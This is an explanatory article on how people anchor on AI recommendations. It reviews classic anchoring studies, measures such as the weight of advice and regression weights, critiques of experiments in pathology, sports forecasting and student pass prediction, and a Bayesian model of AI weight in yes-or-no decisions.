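# Anchoring on AI Recommendations: How It Is Measured and How It Might Be Modelled Over a Series of Decisions

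## What anchoring is and how an AI recommendation can act as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward a value or answer they have already seen. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numerical estimates. A person sees a number (the anchor), then estimates some quantity, and the estimate is closer to that number than it would otherwise have been. The same thing can happen when software shows its answer before a person decides. For example, a doctor may open a scan with a program's diagnosis already on the screen, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default beside an application.

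The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

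Their paper also describes a demonstration in which nobody gives the participants an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and the other saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. Their median estimates were 2,250 and 512, respectively (the correct answer is 40,320). Tversky and Kahneman argue that the students did the first few multiplications and extrapolated too little from the result, so people can anchor on a number they worked out themselves.

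### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, put the effect on a common scale. A calibration group of students estimated 15 quantities with no anchor at all. The experimenters took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other students, who answered the higher-or-lower question and then gave an estimate. The anchoring index compares how far apart the two anchored groups end up with how far apart their anchors were:

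anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

One of the 15 quantities was the length of the Mississippi. *What have I just done?*, a later study of anchoring, gives the anchors as 70 and 2,000 miles. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong that reviews replications, gives the median estimates as 300 and 1,500 miles. The index is therefore (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70), or 0.62. For the wheel it is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. The mean index over all the questions in the 1995 study was 0.49.

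Students who saw no anchor gave a median estimate of 800 miles, so the same calculation can be done for each anchor separately. The low anchor moved the median 500 miles out of a possible 730 (0.68), and the high anchor moved it 700 out of 1,200 (0.58). This version closely resembles the weight of advice, the usual measure when a person gives a first estimate and then revises it. The index describes groups, because its two medians come from different people. A high index is evidence of error only if the anchor deserved no attention.

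### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too early. Later psychologists described this process as a loop, which *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step. The person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they shift it by some amount and check again, stopping at the first plausible value. Because plausible values form a range, the answer depends on which side of the range the person starts from. Someone who finds any length between 500 and 1,500 miles plausible stops near 500 when starting from 70, and near 1,500 when starting from 2,000. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of the field, cites an experiment consistent with this account, in which anchors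 had a stronger effect on questions for which people thought a wide range of answers plausible.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In the largest, 368 people answered three questions from the 1995 set, some with at most seven seconds for each answer. The hurried group took 4.2 seconds on average and the others took 9.9. The anchors had a large effect overall, but it was not significantly larger in the hurried group. Pooled over the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. One study fell well short of its planned sample, and in another the people with a time limit did not report feeling more rushed. Even so, the simple version of the account, in which adjustment only moves away from the anchor, now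 looks doubtful. Röseler and colleagues would drop that assumption but keep the idea of adjustment.

In the second account, selective accessibility, an anchor affects estimates by bringing certain facts to mind, not by giving people a point on a scale to move from. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles looks for reasons why it might be, such as its path across much of a continent and its enormous tributaries. Those facts then come to mind when the person has to estimate its length. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson review, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate moved estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width, although both were in metres. This is expected if the anchor works through what people recall about height. Since then, other groups' experiments have led Röseler and colleagues to regard the account as falsified, and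 a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, found a pattern that fits adjustment better than selective recall.

In the account given by Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues, each further step of adjustment makes the estimate a little better but takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops when the next step would improve the estimate too little to be worth it. As an invented example, suppose the anchor is 100 units from the truth and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first step gains 20 units, the second 16, the seventh about 5.2 and the eighth about 4.2. If a step is worth taking only when it gains at least 5 units, the person should stop after seven steps, with an error of about 21 left over. If it must gain at least 10, they should stop after four, with an error of about 41. In both cases the estimate stays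 on the anchor's side of the truth, even though the person stopped at the right time.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on anchors when the penalty for taking time was higher, but Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike ordinary anchoring experiments that the result may not concern anchoring at all. Röseler and colleagues also found no effect of time limits, which is some evidence against the idea that people adjust less when thinking takes more time or effort, though a deadline differs from a penalty for each second. The metastudy supports that idea in another way, since it found that mental load (a second demand on attention) strengthened anchoring. Some form of adjustment seems the most likely explanation at present, but no version of it yet explains why load matters and a deadline doesn't.

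### How large the effect is

Anchoring is a well-established effect. The largest synthesis so far, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds a Hedges' g of 0.825, meaning that anchoring shifts the average judgement by about four fifths of a standard deviation. The effect stays large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. However, it varies so widely between experiments that 0.825 is a poor guide to any particular task.

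Studies with single large samples also find anchoring. The Many Labs project put four of the 1995 questions to about 5,000 people in 2014 and found clear anchoring on them. According to the LessWrong review, the gaps between the groups' raw estimates were smaller than in the original on every question, even though the standardised effect size, which also depends on how much people's answers vary, was larger. *Twin-2K-500*, a survey of 2,058 Americans by Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), included an anchoring task based partly on the 1974 paper, with a high anchor for some people and a low one for others. The survey reproduced the classic result, and did so again when the same people repeated the task with the same anchors a few weeks later.

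The finding that made anchoring famous, that even an obviously random number pulls people's answers, has held up less well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker effects or none for random numbers, and the metastudy found that less diagnostic anchors (those that tell a person less about the answer) pulled less. In a well-known 2003 experiment, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then said what they would pay for wine or a keyboard. Students with higher digits named higher prices. A 2010 replication that also used personal digits found much the same. Two other replications, in which the experimenters rolled dice in front of the participants, found no effect. Those two also asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, so the dice may not fully explain the difference.

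Unlike an anchor set by rolling dice, an AI's recommendation answers the question the person faces, on the same scale, and comes from a source that presumably knows something. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) gives some idea of the effect this has. It reports an experiment that added hints to a mobile game in which players predict things like flight times and share prices. Most hints were true facts, such as last week's highest price, and the mean anchoring index was 0.61. For 12 questions, the hint was an invented prediction by a member of the game's staff. These predictions moved players consistently further than the facts did and left them in closer agreement with one another. An AI recommendation also supplies a ready-made answer, so the result is relevant here, though 12 questions is a small set.

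### Why an AI recommendation is not a wheel

Gulati, Lozano and colleagues wrote in *BIASeD* (2022) that it was unclear whether familiar cognitive biases appear when people deal with AI systems. Experiments have since shown that people move towards an AI's answer. It is harder to establish whether that movement is a bias, because the answer carries information.

Chapman and Johnson confined their review largely to uninformative anchors because if people agree that a number is irrelevant, any shift it causes in their estimates is an error, whatever its size. With an informative anchor, researchers have to work out how large the shift should be. Suppose a teacher thinks a student has a 60 per cent chance of passing a course, but an AI predicts a fail. The AI is right for 80 per cent of such students who go on to pass and 80 per cent of those who go on to fail. If its errors are independent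 of the teacher's, the odds of a pass drop from 60:40 to (60 × 0.2):(40 × 0.8), which is 12:32, or a 27 per cent chance. The teacher should therefore switch to predicting a fail, and this would be the right decision even if the student went on to pass.

An "anchor" is any value or answer that pulls a later judgement towards itself, and "anchoring bias" is best kept for a pull stronger than the information in the anchor justifies. Researchers disagree about when the pull in an experiment is stronger than justified. The economist Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, thinks people more often move too little towards advice than too much.

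### Two workflows

The timing of the recommendation affects how far people move towards it and how well anyone can observe that movement. In a recommendation-first workflow, the person sees the AI's answer together with the case, which some papers call "concurrent" advice. In a judgement-first workflow, the person answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own.

The wheel experiment has the recommendation-first form. Nobody records what the subjects would have answered without the wheel, so its influence shows only in the comparison between groups. The judgement-first form records an answer before and after the recommendation for every person on every case, but it also adds an anchor, because the figure people first commit to can limit how far they then move. Röseler and colleagues also note a standard finding of research on advice, that people give other people's information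 less weight than their own. A small revision after seeing the AI's answer may therefore reflect anchoring on the first estimate as much as resistance to the AI. For the same reason, a result from one workflow can't be assumed to hold in the other.

### Anchoring and automation bias

People who accept a wrong AI recommendation may be showing automation bias rather than anchoring. In automation bias, people accept an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves, so they adopt its errors and may hardly look at the case. People who anchor still work on the case, but their answer ends up too close to the AI's.

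An average can hide whether everyone moved partway toward the AI's figure or some people copied it while others ignored it. Suppose that ten people would each estimate 50 without help, and the AI's figure is 80. The mean is 65 if all ten move to 65, but also if five answer 80 and five stay at 50. Only the individual answers show which happened, and even then, a person who answers 80 may have checked the case carefully and agreed.

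Individual answers don't help with yes-or-no decisions either, because there is no halfway point to move to. Collins raises this problem about a 2022 experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class after seeing an AI's prediction. The experimenters could observe only whether a worker disagreed with the AI, so workers who started from its answer and adjusted too little would look the same as workers whose rule was to defer to it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Telling the two apart requires a record of how people checked the AI's answer, such as which parts of the file they opened and for how long.

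Anchoring effects found with numerical answers may also not extend to choices. In a small laboratory study of 60 people, Röseler and colleagues replaced the open numerical answer with a choice between two options, and the anchoring effect disappeared.

### Three things that can act as the anchor

Most classic experiments measure one judgement at a time. People who work with an AI usually make sequential decisions, meaning that one person judges a series of cases one after another. At least three things in such a series could act as the anchor, and researchers often do not distinguish between them.

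The AI's answer on the present case is the obvious candidate for an anchor. It changes with every case, and how much it should influence a person's judgment depends on how accurate the AI is on cases of that kind.

A person's own previous decisions can also act as an anchor. An insurance assessor who has just valued one claim at £9,000 may value the next one higher than they would have after valuing one at £900. This anchor is more like the wheel. If cases arrive in random order, the last valuation is relevant to the next claim only as evidence about claims in general, so nearly all of its influence is bias. Some influence is reasonable when cases come in related batches, such as several claims from the same storm.

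A person's first impression of how good the AI is anchors their estimate of its accuracy rather than their answer to a particular case. It affects decisions indirectly, by changing how much weight they give each later recommendation. Early evidence about accuracy is real evidence, so its influence alone doesn't show anchoring. Changing the order of the evidence can test for it, as in the two versions of the multiplication problem. Suppose two people see the same 30 recommendations, with the same hits and misses, but one sees most of the hits early and the other sees most of them late. If the AI's accuracy isn't changing, they should end with the same opinion of it. If the person who saw the hits early still trusts it more, the first impression has had too much weight.

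The experiment by Rastogi and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse these anchors. As Collins recounts it, the workers were told at the outset that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and 15 training cases supported this. On the 36 test cases, its predictions were right only 58 per cent of the time, partly because the experimenters had deliberately reversed eight of them. A worker who accepted a reversed prediction may have been anchored by that answer, or may have sensibly relied on the impression of the AI that the experimenters had created earlier. Agreement with the AI looks the same in both cases. To separate the anchors, an experimenter has to independently vary the answer shown on a given case, the order of the cases, and the AI's early record.

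## Measuring the pull on numerical estimates

Most measurements of how far people move towards numerical advice come from one design, the judge-advisor system. A participant (the "judge") estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. Early studies used questions such as the year the Suez Canal opened, with advice from other people. Researchers later kept the procedure and replaced the human advisor with an AI, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes. This is a judgement-first workflow, and the usual measure taken from it is the weight of advice:

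weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates from a tissue image that 30 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, then sees an AI's estimate of 50 per cent and changes their own to 38. The weight of advice is (38 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 0.4. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier averages of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 for general practitioners who saw an AI's estimate of a patient's cancer risk.

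The first estimate can itself act as an anchor. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu cite past research in which people's final judgements differed depending on whether they had been asked for an initial one.

### Where the ratio breaks down

The ratio works well when the first estimate and the advice are some distance apart and the final estimate lies between them. The invented cases below show what happens otherwise. The "clipped" column follows the common practice of replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The last column is a normalised version of the measure.

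| First estimate | AI's figure | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Clipped | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 50 | 26 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 49 | 50 | 52 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 50 | 52 | undefined | undefined | 0.50 |

The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice. If the two are close, even a small revision produces a very large value, as in the fourth row.

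Clipping removes the huge values, but it can also make advice appear to have influence when it has none. Suppose two people each start at 48, the AI's figure is 50, and both ignore it. For unrelated reasons, one changes their answer to 52 and the other to 44. Their weights of advice are 2 and −2, which average to 0, correctly indicating no influence. After clipping they are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The problem is worst when many first estimates are close to the advice, so some researchers also drop those cases.

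The normalised version avoids values outside the range by using absolute distances:

normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This measure equals the ordinary weight when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's advice. Outside that range, it doesn't show the direction of the change. The person in the second row moved away from the advice but still scores 0.14. The person in the third row went well past the advice and scores 0.75, the same as someone who stopped at 45. If the first estimate equals the advice, any change scores 0.5.

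Another remedy is to pool the cases before dividing. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this for two AI advisors and a human expert. For each advisor, it uses least squares to find the single weight that best predicts people's movements from the gaps between their first estimates and the advice. This pooled weight is an average of the separate weights in which each case counts in proportion to the square of its gap. In the table above, the first case (a gap of 20) would count 400 times as much as the fourth (a gap of 1). The plain average of these two cases' weights is 1.7, and their pooled weight is about 0.41. As a check, the study also averaged clipped weights over cases with a gap of at least five units and found no significant difference between the three advisors.

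Pooling also has a drawback, because people weight advice differently depending on how far it is from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on this and finds that the weight changes nonlinearly with distance. A pooled weight mostly describes how people treat advice far from their own estimate.

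An average weight on advice combines different kinds of response. To separate them, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Their model first separates cases where people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised, then estimates a weight only for the compromises. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the mix varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

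### Regression in place of the ratio

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue for giving up the ratio and fitting a regression to the estimates themselves:

final estimate = b₀ + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × advice + a constant for each person + error

Each person's constant accounts for a general tendency to give high or low answers. If b₁ and b₂ add up to 1, the equation is a rearrangement of the weight of advice formula, and b₂ is the weight. The equation involves no division, so awkward cases don't have to be dropped or clipped. It can also include several advisors at once. Rebholz (2023) reanalysed data on algorithmic and human advice in this way and found that laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm, while experts treated the two alike and gave less weight to advice overall.

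The regression also doesn't require the first estimate to come immediately before the advice. Allowing a gap between them makes new experiments possible, but introduces a problem that the ordinary judge-advisor design mostly avoids. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates both.

### The pathology experiment

Twenty-five pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. They often disagree with one another. All 28 first judged the images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen, along with its explanations and a display of the cells it had detected. In each round, half the images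 came with a 10-second countdown.

The experimenters used estimates from a working AI system instead of inventing them. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, with some estimates too high and others too low.

People's average error was lower with the AI. It fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The round with the AI always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

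Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful effects using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, a person who had been right alone ended up agreeing with a wrong AI. In 29, a person who had been wrong alone ended up agreeing with a correct AI. The paper reports the 38 harmful reversals as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. This rate understates how often people gave way when the AI was wrong, because it is a percentage of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right. There were 19 harmful reversals with the time limit and 19 without. Their average error was larger under the limit (27.8 points against 19.4), but these are small groups and the paper only describes the difference.

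The main evidence for anchoring is the regression of the pathologists' second estimate on their first estimate and the AI's figure. The coefficient was 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's figure. In separate regressions, the AI's coefficient was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. The mean normalised weight was 0.51 overall, and it rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's figure anchored the pathologists and that time pressure strengthened the anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found that time limits made no difference in numerical experiments without AI. Researchers have also tested time limits on yes-or-no decisions made with AI.

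The paper also relates the normalised weight to experience and confidence. Experience was grouped into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and the weight was 0.06 lower for each higher band. This implies a weight 0.18 lower for the most experienced staff than for the least experienced, although only two of the 28 had under 5 years. Each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, was associated with a weight 0.03 lower, a result of borderline significance. Each extra point of confidence in the second estimate was associated with a weight 0.08 higher. This may be because confident people rely more on the AI, or because people feel more confident when they find that their answer is close to the AI's.

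### What the regression would find if nobody used the AI

In an ordinary judge-advisor experiment, a person who ignores the advice can repeat their first number, which gives a weight of advice of 0. After two weeks, few people will remember what they said about each of 20 images, so a pathologist who ignores the AI has to make a new estimate, which will differ from the old one.

The AI's coefficient need not be 0 even if the person never looked at the AI's figure, because the first estimate, the AI's figure and the second estimate are all attempts at the same true value. If the first estimate for an image was 30 and the AI's figure is 50, the true value is probably somewhere in between, and so is a fresh estimate made without seeing the AI's figure. A regression will attribute part of that shift to the AI.

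The following calculation is this reference's own and does not come from the paper. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points across images. The first estimates, the AI's figures and the second estimates each equal the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 15, and all the errors are independent. Nobody uses the AI. The regression then gives the first estimate and the AI the same coefficient:

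20² ÷ (2 × 20² + 15²) = 400 ÷ 1,025 ≈ 0.39

This is a little below the 0.44 in the experiment. The normalised weight would average exactly 0.5, because a fresh estimate is as likely to land near the AI's figure as near the first estimate. The paper's value is 0.51.

The answer depends on the assumptions, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption, with nobody using the AI | Coefficient of first estimate | Coefficient of AI |
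|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| True values vary more (standard deviation 30) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| First estimates are noisier (error 20) | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| People partly repeat their own errors (correlation 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| *Actual result in Rosbach and colleagues* | *0.55* | *0.44* |

The third row is relevant to time pressure. If a deadline makes first estimates noisier, they become a poorer guide to the true value, and the regression gives the AI a larger coefficient even if people rely on it no more than before. First estimates were in fact worse under the countdown, with an average error of 13.6 points without it and 15.3 with it. If the errors follow a bell curve, these averages correspond to standard deviations of about 17 and 19. With these values and the other assumptions unchanged, the AI's coefficient would be 0.43 without the limit and 0.46 with it. This difference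 is roughly half of the increase the paper attributes to stronger anchoring.

A similar problem affects the comparison of good and bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues split the judgements by whether the AI or the person's first estimate was closer to the truth. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when the AI was closer and 0.30 when it was further away, and they take the second figure as a sign that people could not fully disregard poor advice. But splitting the judgements this way guarantees that the AI's estimates track the truth better in the first group. Under the original assumptions, the coefficients would be 0.70 and 0.16 even if nobody used the AI.

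Even the findings on experience could arise this way. If experienced staff answer more consistently from one round to the next, their second estimates will be closer to their first, and their normalised weight will be lower whether or not they are less influenced by the AI. Some of the reversals could also be chance, since a person's answer can cross the threshold, from 24 in one round to 27 in the next, without any influence from the AI.

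The AI probably did pull the pathologists' estimates, but the experiment can't show by how much. Their errors shrank, which wouldn't have happened if they had only guessed afresh. People also probably repeat some of their own errors, because someone who mistakes inflamed tissue for tumour in one round is likely to do it again in the next. The fourth row of the table shows that if they did this and nobody used the AI, its coefficient would be well below the observed 0.44. Finally, the two observed coefficients add up to 0.99, as they should if people were averaging the two figures, whereas under the original assumptions they would add up to only 0.78.

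A control group would show how much of the coefficient is due to the AI's influence. Some of the staff, chosen at random, would judge the images again after two weeks without seeing the AI's figures. The experimenters would then run the same regression for this group, still including the AI's figures. Any coefficient for the AI in this group would come from the shared true value, and subtracting it from the other group's coefficient would give the AI's influence. Making the same comparison separately with and without the countdown would test whether time pressure strengthens the pull. The experiment had no such group, and the paper doesn't mention this in its discussion of limitations, which covers the small sample, the realism of the task and the artificial countdown. The paper does warn that regression weights are hard to interpret when judge and advisor draw on the same information, but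 it doesn't discuss what the coefficient would be if the AI had no influence.

### Randomising the figure people see

The problem disappears if the experimenter randomly assigns each person to see a high or a low figure. The true value is then the same on average in both groups, so people who ignore the figure will give the same answers on average whichever one they see. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment used the same logic, but here the number looks like advice.

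Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, measured the pull of advice on probability estimates shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games. They asked 273 people, many of them involved in the sports being played, to estimate the probability that a given team would win each of up to 24 matches in football, handball or field hockey. For each match, they randomly showed each person either no advice or a high or low figure labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The researchers had produced these figures themselves by working out a realistic probability from betting odds and shifting it up or down. The high and low figures were about 15 percentage points apart.

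People who saw the high figure gave estimates 4.75 points higher than people who saw the low one, about a third of the distance between the figures (an anchoring index of 0.32). The pull was 5.4 points for figures labelled as an AI's and 4.1 for those labelled as an expert's, but the difference was not statistically significant. People were slightly more confident in their answers after seeing an AI's figure.

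About half of the participants said afterwards that neither source had helped them. Their estimates still differed by 2.7 points depending on which figure they had seen, so asking people whether advice influenced them is a poor way to measure its influence. The pull was largest, at 8.6 points, among those who named the AI as the most helpful source. It was also somewhat larger among people who rated their own expertise lower (5.9 points against 4.1). This is in line with the pathology result, but Wunderlich and colleagues did not test whether these subgroups differed.

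The matches people judged without advice show a weakness in the design. On average, people were too optimistic about the named team, and their unaided estimates were already about as high as the high figures. Nearly all of the movement therefore came from the low figures pulling estimates down. The effect might have been larger if the figures had been placed evenly around people's unaided estimates.

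This is better evidence than the pathology experiment that a figure on the screen moves people's estimates, but it doesn't show that they moved too far. The figures were close to realistic probabilities, which predicted the matches better than unaided participants did, so paying some attention to them was sensible. Inventing the figures also gives experimenters more control, but invented figures can't reproduce the particular mistakes of a real system, which is why Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI. Adding a random shift to a real AI's output would keep some of the control and some of the realism.

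### Advice that deserves no weight

Experiments can avoid the dispute over how far people should move their estimates by giving them uninformative advice, for which the correct weight is 0.

Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a German dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, measured this pull with numbers presented as computer-generated and random. Participants were told that the numbers had no validity, but still did not fully discount them. In 2017 Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt published further experiments with estimates from a random number generator, and the pull remained when they allowed for the weight people had deliberately given the advice. According to *Context of advice*, giving such advice any weight makes judgements worse.

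Schultze traces the overuse to two causes. Some people wrongly believed that the numbers were informative, a mistake about the source that better evidence could correct. The other cause is selective accessibility, in which seeing a number makes people think of facts that fit it. Later experiments have cast doubt on that account, so the overuse itself is better supported than the explanation for it.

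Schultze's participants saw the numbers as advice on the question itself, which may explain the apparent conflict with the weak or absent effects of random numbers in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. An AI's wrong answers are also presented as advice, usually without a warning that they are worthless.

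## Yes-or-no decisions made after seeing the AI's answer

Many decisions people make with an AI have only two possible answers. A bank grants or refuses a loan, and a radiologist reports a fracture or doesn't. The weight of advice is of little use here, so researchers instead count how often people agree with the AI. To judge whether people agree too often, researchers need a model of how much the AI's answer should count.

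### A weight on the AI's answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed such a model. (The journal version appeared in 2022, and its first experiment is the one with student records that Collins criticises.) The model starts from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a person has to predict whether a student will pass a class. They know how often students pass in general (the prior), they have some facts about this student, and they see the AI's prediction. If the facts and the prediction are independent of each other among students who pass, and also among those who fail, the theorem multiplies the three together:

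odds of a pass = case evidence × AI's answer × prior odds

The case evidence is the probability of seeing these facts about a student who will pass, divided by the probability of seeing them about one who will fail. The AI's answer contributes a ratio of the same kind. If the AI is right for 70 per cent of the students in each group, its prediction of a pass multiplies the odds of a pass by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3.

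Rastogi and colleagues then raise each term to a power:

odds of a pass = (case evidence)^α × (AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

When all three powers are 1, the equation reduces to Bayes' theorem. The power on the AI's answer, β, is the AI weight. When β is above 1, the person treats the AI's answer as stronger evidence than it is, which is how the model represents anchoring. The same equation can represent other biases, such as confirmation bias, where γ is above 1 and the person's prior opinion counts for too much.

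Suppose a student's record favours a fail by 3 to 1, passes and fails are equally common, and an AI that is 70 per cent accurate predicts a pass. With β = 1, the odds of a pass are (1 ÷ 3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.78, a probability of 0.44, so the person should still predict a fail. With β = 2, the AI's ratio is squared, the probability rises to 0.64, and the person predicts a pass. The table shows other differences between people that can lead to the same answer.

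| What the person does | Probability of a pass | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly (β = 1) | 0.44 | Fail |
| Anchors on the AI (β = 2) | 0.64 | Pass |
| Has β = 1 but believes the AI is 85 per cent accurate | 0.65 | Pass |
| Has β = 1 but gives the record too little weight (α = 0.5) | 0.57 | Pass |
| Has β = 1 but finds a mistake 1.5 times as bad if it went against the AI | 0.44 | Pass |

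The third row matters most for experiments. A person who overestimates the AI's accuracy, perhaps because the experimenter overstated it, gives almost the same probability as a person who anchors. An experimenter therefore can't tell from one choice whether a person is anchoring or trusts the AI too much. In this example, any β above about 1.3 would lead to a prediction of "pass", as would any believed accuracy above 75 per cent.

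Collecting more choices doesn't help with the fourth row. When passes and fails are equally common, a person with α = 0.5 and β = 1 makes the same choice on every case as a person with α = 1 and β = 2. Halving both powers takes the square root of the odds, which never moves them across 1. Choices alone therefore show only how much the AI's answer counts relative to the person's own evidence.

The last row comes from a different theory. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, suppose that people suffer an extra loss when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. For instance, a judge may get into trouble for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, if an algorithm had recommended detention. Such a judge can have accurate beliefs and still follow the algorithm too often. In the example, answering "fail" has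 a 0.44 probability of being wrong and a loss of 1.5 if it is, so the expected loss is 0.66. Answering "pass" has a 0.56 probability of being wrong and a loss of 1 if it is, so the expected loss is 0.56. The person therefore answers "pass" while thinking a fail more likely. An experimenter could detect this by asking for a probability as well as a choice, and could partly separate anchoring from trust by asking how accurate people think the AI is.

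The benchmark of β = 1 also depends on the independence assumption, which often fails. When a person and an AI share information, β = 1 can be too high. In the second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, the AI used seven facts about each student, and the participants could see all seven. If one of those facts is misleading, it may mislead both the person and the AI, so the AI's answer gives that person less information than its accuracy suggests. Someone who already made perfect use of the facts would learn nothing from the AI, and the right weight would be 0.

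### Giving people more time

In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time helps people adjust away from a wrong answer. Each of the 47 online workers saw 36 student records, with facts such as weekly study hours and past failures, together with the AI's predictions. The AI's stated accuracy was 85 per cent, but its actual accuracy on these records was 58.3 per cent.

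The eight records with reversed predictions were probe trials, in which the recommendation is wrong but the person has the knowledge to reject it. The experimenters chose them from records that the AI had classified correctly with moderate confidence. They divided the 36 records into four blocks of nine, each with two probes, and gave each worker the four time limits (10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per record) in random order. Workers could not move on until the time ran out.

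On the probes, workers disagreed with the AI 48 per cent of the time with a 10-second limit and 67 per cent with a 25-second limit. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 1 percentage point per second, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so 15 more seconds could add anything from about 1.5 to 27 points. On the other records, workers disagreed with the AI about 10 per cent of the time whatever the time limit.

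Rastogi and colleagues conclude that time reduces anchoring. However, they measured the rate of agreement instead of estimating β, reasoning that a higher β produces more agreement. But as Collins points out, one can't tell from agreement alone how a person reached it.

In their own model, whether a worker should accept the reversed predictions depends on how accurate the worker believes the AI is. On the probes, the AI had originally given the correct answer a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, which is odds of 1.5 to 4. Suppose a worker reads the records as well as the AI does, treats its answer as independent evidence and has β = 1. If this worker believes the stated accuracy of 85 per cent, the AI's answer carries odds of 5.7, and the worker should accept all eight reversed predictions. If the worker has realised that the accuracy is 58.3 per cent, the AI's answer carries odds of only 1.4, and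 the worker should reject all eight. The real workers were between these two extremes, so they could have been giving the AI too much weight or too little.

More time can change the pull of the AI's answer, but it also lets people read the record properly. Suppose that after 10 seconds a worker has noticed enough to favour the correct answer by 2 to 1, and after 25 seconds by 4 to 1. If the worker believes the AI is 70 per cent accurate and β = 1 throughout, they should accept the AI's wrong answer at 10 seconds and reject it at 25. Disagreement would rise with time even though nobody was anchored. A group that judged the same records without the AI at each time limit would have shown how much of the rise came from better reading, but the experiment had no such group.

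### A rule for dividing up the time

In practice, an organisation with many cases can't give people ample time for all of them. Rastogi and colleagues therefore worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time. Their starting point is an expression for how often a person working with an AI will be right:

accuracy = P(agree, if the AI is right) × P(AI is right) + (1 − P(agree, if the AI is wrong)) × (1 − P(AI is right))

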